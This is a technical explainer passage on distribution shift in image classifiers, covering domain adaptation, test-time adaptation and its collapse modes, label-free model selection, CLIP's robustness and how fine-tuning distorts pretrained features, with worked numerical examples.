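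Users can therefore treat scattered agreements as a warning, but a straight agreement line doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, another remake of CIFAR-10, both lines fitted almost perfectly but had different slopes, and the average error was 3.9 points. Ranking models is less demanding than estimating their accuracy. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy without labels, rankings by a simpler agreement measure correlated with the true rankings at 0.979 on one shifted dataset and 0.926 on another, even though the models' confidence was badly calibrated on both.

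Agreement between networks is not a reliable guide to accuracy when they make the same mistakes. In the example where every model relies on the background in a fifth of the photographs, the models agree on those photographs in both domains. Because their agreement doesn't change, the method predicts no loss, but the better model's accuracy falls from 92% to 72%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes adding evidence from a separate, broadly pretrained model, because estimates that use only the model under test become less reliable under distribution shift. The second model could expose the error in the cow photographs if it doesn't use the background in the same way.

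## Adapting a model to a new domain without labels

Hospital B can use its unlabelled X-rays to change a classifier as well as to estimate its accuracy. The methods depend on which data the developers have and when. In unsupervised domain adaptation, they train a model on labelled images from A and unlabelled images from B. In domain generalisation, they have labelled images from several hospitals but nothing from B. In test-time adaptation, the classifier is already in use at B, and the software updates it from each new batch of unlabelled images, usually without access to A's data.

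### Adversarial alignment

If A's and B's images had the same distribution of representations, a final layer fitted to A's labels might also work at B. This is the idea behind alignment, which tries to shrink the divergence term in the bound on target error. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a method known as DANN, which trains three components together. A feature extractor turns each image into a representation, a label classifier predicts the diagnosis from the representation, and a domain classifier predicts which hospital the image came from. Each training step works like this:

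1. The software takes equal numbers of source and target images, and the feature extractor computes their representations.
2. The label classifier predicts a diagnosis for each source image. Comparing these predictions with the labels gives the label loss $L_y$.
3. The domain classifier predicts the hospital for every image, which gives the domain loss $L_d$.
4. The software adjusts each classifier to reduce its own loss.
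5. It adjusts the feature extractor to reduce $L_y$ and increase $L_d$.

With $\mu$ for the step size and $\lambda$ for the weight on alignment, the last step changes the feature extractor's parameters $\theta_f$ as follows:

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

The minus sign inside the brackets reverses the gradient from the domain classifier. If B's images are brighter than A's, the domain classifier learns to use brightness, and the reversed gradient then trains the feature extractor to encode less information about brightness. Ganin and colleagues raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain classifier's signal is noisy early in training.

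The table compares the method's accuracy on four pairs of datasets with that of a network without adaptation and one trained on target labels.

| Source and target | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain digits to digits over photographs | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic to real house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
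| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

Adaptation failed in the reverse direction of the second row, from handwritten digits to house numbers. Accuracy on the house numbers, which vary much more in appearance, stayed at about 25%.

For a fairer comparison, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) tried 100 random settings for each method on each transfer and used target labels to pick the best. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, DANN raised average accuracy from 62.6% to 65.7%. It gained 10.5 points when adapting from photographs to clip art, but did slightly worse than no adaptation on two of the 12 transfers. The best method, MCC, which discourages predictions split between classes, averaged 69.8%. But on digits overlaid on photographs, MCC reached only 63.1%, while DANN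 reached 93.8%.

Musgrave and colleagues also found that published comparisons had exaggerated the progress since DANN. Papers from 2021 reported that the best new method beat DANN by 20.3 points on average on the Office-Home transfer with the largest difference. In Musgrave and colleagues' own tests, the largest difference was 7.9 points.

### How alignment mixes up classes

The domain classifier predicts only which domain an image came from, so its loss doesn't penalize the feature extractor for giving B's pneumonia images the same representations as A's healthy ones, as in the earlier example of perfectly aligned domains with opposite answers. Some mixing of classes is also unavoidable when class frequencies differ between the domains, as with the two hospitals where 50% and 5% of patients had pneumonia.

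*Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) points out that developers can't easily check whether this is happening, because the check depends on the target's class frequencies. For developers who know that the source and target frequencies differ a lot, the paper suggests a later version of DANN that reweights the source classes first. Another variant, CDAN, uses the predicted class during alignment, so it depends on those predictions being mostly right. In Musgrave and colleagues' test on Office-Home, CDAN scored 66.0%, almost the same as DANN.

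### Adaptation with newer pretrained networks

Broad pretraining now often matters more than the choice of adaptation method. CLIP, a network pretrained on images paired with text, can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. According to the survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a ResNet-50 version of CLIP averaged 71.8% accuracy on Office-Home without training on that dataset. ProDe, which adapts without source images, reached 81.1% with the same kind of network.

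Another survey, *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), found that the choice of image encoder was the main influence on accuracy, and that unadapted CLIP easily beat various older adaptation methods. The adapted versions of CLIP had similar accuracy on a given target whichever source domain they used. This suggests they learned little from the source labels and relied mostly on CLIP's predictions for the target images.

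### Several source domains and no target data

Without any images from B, developers can look for features that work the same way in all their training hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for a representation $\phi$ on which one final layer $w$ is the best possible choice in every training domain:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'} R_d(w'\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every domain } d$$

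Here $R_d$ is the average loss in domain $d$.

Suppose the photographs of cows and camels come from two countries. Shape indicates the right animal in 85% of photographs in both countries, while the background does so in 95% in the first and 80% in the second. If the representation includes both features, the best weight on the background is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ in the first country and $\ln(0.80/0.20) \approx 1.39$ in the second, so no single final layer is best in both. If the representation includes only shape, its best weight is 1.73 in both. IRM therefore removes the background from the representation, whereas ordinary training on the pooled photographs would keep it.

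IRM assumes that a relationship that holds in every training domain will also hold in the target. If the background predicted the label correctly 95% of the time in both countries, IRM would not stop the classifier from relying on it, and the classifier could fail in a third country with different backgrounds. The training domains therefore need to differ from each other in the same respect that the target differs from them.

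Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite for comparing such methods with ordinary training. They held out one domain at a time, tried 20 random settings for each algorithm, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. The first two results columns below give averages over all seven datasets. The last two give results for Coloured MNIST, a set of digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the representations in different domains.

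| Method | All datasets, settings chosen on training domains | All datasets, settings chosen on target | Coloured digits, settings chosen on training domains | Coloured digits, settings chosen on target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

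No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever rule Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used to choose the settings. IRM did much better on the coloured digits, the kind of problem it suits, but only when they used target labels to choose its settings. A developer who lacks those labels wouldn't know which settings to use.

Their version of ordinary training was also stronger than earlier ones, with a larger network and more varied alterations to the training images. They acknowledge that the competing methods might improve with further work too.

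Without target images, DANN can only align the source domains with each other, and Sicilia and colleagues note that the original bound does not include the distance between sources. A newer bound does, but it also includes the distance from the sources to the target, which aligning the sources does not necessarily reduce.

More recent work still gives little reason to prefer special training methods. *Robust deep learning under distribution shift* (2026), a doctoral thesis that proposes a new method, reports that many existing methods improve little on ordinary training. The choice of pretrained network again makes a difference. *MC-PanDA++* (2026) compared several pretrained encoders on four benchmarks for identifying and outlining everything in an image, with training on the source domain only. DINOv2, pretrained on unlabelled images, gave the strongest and most consistent results, while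 SigLIP2, pretrained on images and text, did moderately well. The comparison didn't test whether a domain-generalisation algorithm would have helped any of the encoders.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Once a classifier is in use, the simplest way to adapt it is to change how it rescales its internal measurements. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which apply this formula to each measurement $x$:

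$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-m}{s} + \beta$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the measurement's mean and standard deviation, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ in training. In ordinary use, $m$ and $s$ come from the training data.

Suppose one measurement has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on A's images, but a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 4 on B's because B's scanner is brighter. Normalizing with A's statistics turns a value of 14 into 2 before the scale and shift, so an average image from B looks like an unusually bright one from A. Normalizing with statistics from a batch of B's images turns it into 0, the same value an average image from A gets with A's statistics. This correction needs no labels or further training.

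### Tent and entropy minimisation

Tent, a method from 2021, recomputes these statistics and then also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the model's predictions more confident. For a batch of $B$ images, its loss is the average entropy of the predictions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_c p_c(x_i)\,\ln p_c(x_i)$$

Entropy is highest when the model assigns every class equal probability and zero when it assigns all the probability to one class. The loss doesn't depend on whether that class is correct.

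Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia, but the model gives "healthy" a probability of 60% and pneumonia 40%. Let $p$ be the probability of "healthy" and $z = \ln(p/(1-p))$ its log-odds, which start at 0.41. The gradient of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

The gradient starts at about −0.10, so reducing the entropy means raising $z$. If each step changes $z$ by the size of the gradient, the probability of "healthy" is 62% after one step, 75% after five and 90% after ten. Over those ten steps, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33, but the usual loss for the correct answer rises from 0.92 to 2.30. The gradient shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1, so entropy minimisation can do almost nothing to undo a confident mistake.

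Tent can still help because all the images share $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If most predictions in a batch are right, the updates that make those predictions more confident may also move an uncertain image to the correct side of the decision boundary.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) uses CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity as test data.

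| Severity | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Across all 75 combinations, using new statistics alone improved accuracy by an average of 12.2 points and Tent improved it by 13.3, so most of Tent's benefit came from the statistics. The gains were largest for noise, at 26 to 28 points, and smallest for weather effects, at about five.

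Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 combinations, and using new statistics alone did so in seven. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or blur, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small; Tent lost 1.1 percentage points under the mildest brightness change.

### How predictions collapse

Under other conditions, entropy minimisation can make a model give the same answer to every image. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models predicted particular classes before and after adaptation. Two of the three tests used models trained to find tumours in tissue images from one hospital, and the third used an ImageNet model on foggy photographs.

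| Target data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tissue from hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue from hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Foggy photographs | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 4, adaptation brought the predicted share of tumour samples closer to the true share. At hospital 5, the adapted model missed every tumour, although about half the samples had one. Nielen and colleagues argue that the shift had already moved many tumour images into the part of the representation that the model labelled normal. Entropy minimisation then pulled this mixed group closer together, which drew in more images and made the next update even more biased.

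In *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation*, Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple case that adaptation can make a model assign every pixel to the same class. Suppose a model labels 80 pixels as background and 20 as foreground, all with 60% confidence, and adaptation can only shift every log-odds by the same amount. The background pixels push this shift in their direction with four times the total force of the foreground pixels, so repeated updates eventually turn every pixel into background. The proof applies when the initial confidence is at most about 68%.

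Real updates don't move every pixel equally, but the same paper reports similar failures on photographs of skin lesions, where the lesion often fills only a small part of the image. The model's Dice score was 0.486 before adaptation. One form of entropy minimisation lowered it to 0.427, and another, which adjusted the model's text prompts, lowered it to 0.006. The first form improved results on another dataset, where the foreground and background were closer in size.

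### Small, mixed and unbalanced batches

*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies three common conditions that make test-time adaptation unstable, and traces much of the problem to batch normalisation. A small batch gives noisy estimates of the mean and standard deviation. A batch that mixes foggy and noisy images gives averages that suit neither kind. Normalising an unbalanced batch can remove useful information. For example, if every patient in a specialist clinic's batch has pneumonia, subtracting the batch average removes part of what distinguishes those images from healthy ones.

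Batch size had a modest effect in Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment on six types of corruption. Tent's accuracy was 83.8% with 32 images per batch, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512, compared with 68.5% for the unadapted model. They also let the methods adapt through 256 consecutive batches without a reset, and none collapsed. But each block of batches contained only one type of corruption, so this test was easier than one on the mixed data that Niu and colleagues describe.

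Other normalisation layers avoid part of the problem because they calculate statistics within each image. Niu and colleagues found that networks with these layers were more stable, but entropy minimisation still made them collapse under severe shifts. The tissue model that collapsed at hospital 5 used layers of this kind.

### What EATA and SAR change

EATA adds three safeguards to Tent. It ignores predictions with high entropy, ignores images whose predictions resemble those it has already used, and penalises changes to parameters that matter for the source data. Its usual entropy limit is $0.4\ln C$ for $C$ classes. With two classes the limit is 0.28, so only predictions with a confidence above about 92% would count. The 60% prediction in the earlier example has an entropy of 0.67, so EATA would ignore it.

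In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, EATA improved accuracy by 12.25 points, almost exactly as much as new statistics alone. Their similarity limit may explain this. They discarded images whose predictions had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to a running average of predictions. With ten equally common classes, a confident prediction has a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ to an average spread evenly over the classes, so the filter probably rejected most images. The result is weak evidence about how EATA would perform with a more suitable limit.

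SAR also removes high-entropy predictions, because Niu and colleagues found that some of them produce very large gradients that can start a collapse. For the remaining images, it looks for parameters $\theta$ where the entropy stays low even after a small change $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ H(x;\theta+\epsilon)$$

A single misleading image is then less likely to make the model much worse. SAR also restores the model when its loss suggests that a collapse has begun. Its successor, SAR², keeps a running average representation for each class and uses these averages to penalise correlations between features and any bias of the representation towards one class. SAR² was 21.9 points more accurate than SAR on one version of ResNet-50 when unbalanced classes arrived over a long period.

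These filters can't reliably remove confident mistakes. In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked the images selected by DeYO, a later method that also tests whether shuffling an image's pieces changes the prediction. The model had predicted only about 60–70% of the selected images correctly. On PACS, DeYO used 28% of the test images, but only 15% of the test images were both used and correctly predicted.

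Nielen and colleagues instead keep all the images and give each predicted class equal influence on the loss. If a model classifies 85% of images as normal, each of those images counts for less than one it classifies as a tumour. This counteracts the majority class's tendency to dominate training, and they report that it prevented collapse in their tests.

### Choosing a model without target labels

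For every method, a developer must choose settings and when to stop training. A validator is a score that ranks the resulting models without target labels. The simplest is accuracy on source data, but it is a poor indicator of whether alignment has mixed up the target classes. Average prediction entropy on target data is risky because a collapsed model gets a perfect score.

The information maximisation score partly solves this by also rewarding variety:

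$$\text{IM} = H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

A two-class model that predicts the same class for every input scores zero. A confident model that uses both classes equally scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, even if it swaps the two classes.

Reverse validation, which Ganin and colleagues used in some of their experiments, has a similar weakness. It labels the target data with the adapted model, trains a second model on those labels to adapt from target back to source, and checks its predictions against the true source labels. If the first model swaps cows and camels and the second swaps them back, the score is perfect even though every target label is wrong.

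Musgrave and colleagues tested several validators and found that the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong model was usually larger than the differences between adaptation methods. For adaptation from Amazon product pictures to webcam images, the best available model was about 95% accurate, but choosing by the information maximisation score gave one that was 77% accurate, about the same as with no adaptation.

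Published results often hide this problem. Musgrave and colleagues checked 35 papers with official code and found that 30 used all the target labels to choose their models. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that the methods it compares against still reported their best accuracy according to target labels. For its own method, it also reports results with label-free selection.

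A newer approach combines many validators. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, trained nine adaptation algorithms for each of seven transfers between brain-scan or chest X-ray datasets, and saved 150 versions of each. Within each algorithm, they used each validator to pick one version. They averaged the predictions of the picked versions to get a provisional label for each target image, then chose the version whose predictions best matched those labels.

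| How the model was chosen | Average target accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Using target labels | 90.8% |
| Agreement with the nominated models | 84.5% |
| Best single validator | 81.5% |
| Performance on source data | 80.7% |

Agreement recovered about a third of the accuracy that the best single validator lost. The 90.8% is probably a little too high a target, because it is the best of 1,350 scores on the same images and some of it will be luck. Agreement can fail when most candidates make the same mistake.

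A hospital using test-time adaptation should keep an unadapted copy of the model and compare their predictions. If the adapted model's share of "normal" results rises from 85% to 100% while the unadapted copy's stays at 85%, staff should stop the updates and restore the original model. A share of 85% would be harder to interpret on its own, since the hospital might really have that many healthy patients. Niu and colleagues also mention methods that reset the model at regular intervals or raise an alarm when its estimated performance falls.

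### What a few labels change

As few as 100 labelled images can be enough to choose between two models. Suppose an adapted and an unadapted classifier disagree on 15% of B's X-rays, and the adapted one is right on four-fifths of those. On 100 random images, the adapted classifier would get about nine more right, with a standard deviation of just under four, so it would score higher in nearly every such sample.

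Developers can't reliably pick the best of 1,350 models with the same 100 labels, because some models would score well by chance. They could first use a validator to make a shortlist. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes a related approach, which first estimates the models' accuracy from their agreement and then refines the estimate with labels for a few images.

Labels can also improve the model itself. Ganin and colleagues added ten labelled photographs of each of 43 traffic signs to 100,000 synthetic images and about 31,000 unlabelled photographs. The error was lowest when they trained on all three, though they describe the test as only preliminary.

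Labels don't always make up for a weaker starting network. In *Unified modality separation* (2025), five older methods that request labels for selected target images scored between 72.8% and 77.7% on Office-Home. ProDe scored 81.1% by adapting CLIP without any target labels.

Musgrave and colleagues argue that developers should use any target labels they have for training, since those labels will improve the model. But a hospital that trains a diagnostic tool on all its labels has none left to check whether the adapted model is better than the old one. It makes sense to set aside a random sample for that check before training on the rest.

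## Broad pretraining and the cost of fine-tuning

Many of the strongest results in domain adaptation start from CLIP, a pretrained network. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP lost much less accuracy on new image collections than earlier networks did, and researchers still disagree about why. Developers can lose part of this advantage when they fine-tune CLIP for their own task.

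### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into lists of numbers of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ images with their texts (32,768 pairs in Radford and colleagues' runs). The program computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$, which gives an $N \times N$ table with the true pairs on its diagonal. Training then raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers the others by minimising

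$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{k s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{k s_{ij}}} + \ln\frac{e^{k s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{k s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term rewards finding the right text for each image, and the second rewards finding the right image for each text. The scale $k$ is also learned, up to a maximum of 100.

A user can then classify images without training CLIP on the task, which researchers call zero-shot use. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence most similar to the image. With $k = 100$, if an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the dog sentence and 0.25 to the cat sentence, the scores differ by 5 and the probability of "dog" is $1/(1+e^{-5}) \approx 99.3\%$. The encoded sentences act as the weights of an output layer, so the user doesn't have to fit that layer to labelled images.

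The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet this way, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which had trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. Putting "A photo of a" before the class name, instead of using the name alone, raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5. CLIP was weak on specialised tasks, including classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue and counting objects.

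On seven collections of new images, the gap between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on the new images was up to 75% smaller for zero-shot CLIP models than for networks trained on ImageNet. On Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set, for example, CLIP's accuracy fell by about six percentage points, compared with about 12 for most earlier networks.

### Tracing the gain to the training images

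CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so its results alone couldn't show which difference mattered. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five candidates in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the number of images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the sentences used in testing and the matching loss. Earlier studies had ruled out the number of images, because more data from the same source doesn't change effective robustness, which is the accuracy on new data beyond what accuracy on familiar data predicts.

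To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some networks to match the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and others to predict the photographs' usual class labels. In both groups, accuracy on new images followed roughly the same line against ImageNet accuracy, and neither group was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

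They also did the reverse, keeping a broad set of images and removing nearly all the language. They took a network pretrained without text on about 15 million Flickr images from the YFCC collection, and fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the new test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

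The remaining candidates made little difference. Rewording the test sentences changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would have, and networks trained on ImageNet with similar matching losses gained little or none.

These experiments are good evidence that CLIP's robustness doesn't require learning from language. Captions still mattered indirectly, because they let developers use hundreds of millions of varied images that nobody had labelled. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that more descriptive text also helped directly. Training CLIP on it raised overall accuracy and made accuracy on each class depend less on how common that class was in the training data.

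Training on images from more sources doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models separately on six web sources and found that no source was best on every test. Images from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while images from Reddit gave the most robustness to household objects in unusual positions. Models trained on an equal mix of YFCC and LAION were between the models trained on each source alone in robustness, whether the mix contained 15 million images or all 30 million.

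### Were the test domains already in the data?

Fang and colleagues' result does not establish what the broad data contributes. Varied images might teach a network features that work in many settings, or the web data might already contain the supposedly new domains. ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet classes, is new to a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but the web contains many drawings.

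In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation by removing the training images most like the test images. They started with about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet's training set. For each test drawing, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was. This removed 8.3 million images. They then trained CLIP again from scratch.

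Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The new model scored 68.3% on ImageNet, and the line for ImageNet-trained networks predicts only about 14% on the drawings for a model with that score. Close matches in the training data therefore accounted for about five points of a 36-point advantage. But the researchers pointed out that many drawings remained in the training data. For example, they had deleted drawings of dogs that resembled a test drawing of a dog, but the model could still have learned how drawings work from drawings of cats.

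Another team with several of the same members removed whole styles. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous. They used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the collection. They set the thresholds strictly enough that 98% of the images assigned to a style belonged to it. This gave them one dataset of 57 million photographs and another of 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

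| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them. The proportion lost was about the same for most rendition test sets and for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect it to hold for larger training sets. They also found that at least 6.4% of the images left after pruning in a dataset from the 2023 study were renditions.

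The two experiments are compatible. CLIP needs drawings in its training data to do well on the test drawings, but they don't have to be near-copies. So for drawings and paintings, much of its apparent ability to handle a new domain came from training on that domain.

The case is less clear for photographs. CLIP models trained only on photographs were as robust as those trained on mixed LAION images when tested on photographs from other sources or of objects at unusual angles. This fits the idea that broad data teaches general features, but LAION probably also contains many photographs taken at unusual angles, and nobody removed them. Photographs also helped somewhat with renditions, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. A hospital should still be cautious, because its scanner's images may be rare on the web, and CLIP's scores on drawings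 are weak evidence of how well it would handle a domain missing from its training data.

### Distortions that are new to web data

One way to avoid the problem is to test models on images that are unlikely to be on the web. The usual benchmark for damaged images, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs, but web images often have these faults too. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six stranger distortions for *LAION-C* and applied each at five strengths to photographs from ImageNet's validation set, sorted into 16 broad classes.

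The table gives accuracy for one large network, pretrained on two billion LAION images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column shows its accuracy after further training on images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of matching colour replace its tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical line segments replace its details | 51.2% | 93.6% |
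| Glitched | Segments and colour channels shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares of a grid become lighter or darker | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping shapes cover it | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Patches of other images cover it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The network scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs, so it lost between 12 and 75 percentage points on the distorted ones. The scores after further training show that the distorted images still contained enough information to identify most of the objects.

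Li and colleagues checked that LAION-C's distortions were unfamiliar by comparing image representations. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40. LAION-C is therefore further from LAION's web data, though LAION may still contain some similar images.

They then compared 19 university students with 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to choose a class. The best models were about as accurate as the best students on the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images, and far more accurate on the other three distortions. The students still beat every model when the vertical-line distortion was strongest. In similar tests a few years earlier, people had been far more accurate than the models.

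This result is evidence that some modern networks can cope with distortions they have probably never seen. It is weaker evidence that they handle new domains in general, because the distorted photographs came from ImageNet and many of the models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Comparing the best of about 60 models with the best of 19 people also favours the models somewhat. The models made different mistakes from the students, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes used the background, which would help only when the background still fits the object.

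Pretraining on image-text pairs alone doesn't guarantee such results. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared zero-shot CLIP with standard ImageNet networks and found that CLIP was more robust to natural shifts but generally no better on the other kinds of shift tested.

### Why fine-tuning can undo the gain

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained network to make it more accurate on their own data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning can leave the network less accurate on other data than freezing its representation and training only the output layer.

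The problem starts with the new output layer, whose weights are usually random at first. The training signal for the earlier layers passes through those weights, so the earlier layers adjust to a poor output layer while it is still improving. Their features change more for inputs like the fine-tuning examples than for other inputs. The output layer then fits the changed features and works less well on the other inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

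A small example shows the effect. Suppose each input has two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained network computes one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and the output layer multiplies it by $v$. Pretraining has already found the ideal values $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the output layer only needs to reach $v = 1$. In all the fine-tuning examples, however, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The loss is $(vb_1 - 1)^2$ and its gradients are

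$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 2(vb_1-1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_1} = 2(vb_1-1)\,v, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_2} = 0$$

With very small steps, these updates keep $b_1^2 - v^2$ constant. The final values therefore depend on where $v$ starts:

| Starting $v$ | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Answer for $x=(1,0)$ | Answer for $x=(0,1)$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
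| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The right answer is 1 for both inputs. In the first two rows, the fine-tuned model fits the fine-tuning examples perfectly but gives a wrong answer for an input that varies in the other direction. Stopping early wouldn't help, because $v$ never reaches 1 during training. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for larger two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are good and the new data varies in directions missing from the fine-tuning data, the error on the new data stays above a positive lower bound throughout training.

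They also tested real networks, including CLIP, on ten shifts:

| Method | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tune every layer | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the output layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the output layer first, then every layer | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the output layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten new datasets. The exceptions were the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, which closely resemble the originals. Full fine-tuning can also do better when the pretrained features are poor, because it can improve them.

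Feature distortion is probably only part of the explanation. In the example, the feature for $x = (0,1)$ doesn't change at all, but when Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a network on animal photographs, its representation moved nearly as much for new images (0.0167) as for familiar ones (0.0188). Radford and colleagues also found that accuracy on new data can fall without any distortion. When they kept CLIP's encoder frozen and fitted a new output layer to ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven new collections fell slightly. Accuracy rose noticeably on the rebuilt ImageNet test set and fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other renditions. An output layer can give too much weight to features that work only on ImageNet, even when the representation stays the same.

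### Training the output layer first

One possible remedy, shown in the last rows of both tables, is to freeze the representation and train the output layer until it fits well, then fine-tune every layer. In the small example, the first stage brings $v$ to 1, so no error is left to change $b_1$. In real networks some error remains, but the representation changes much less than with fine-tuning alone. For the animal photographs, it moved by 0.0011 on familiar images and 0.0009 on new ones.

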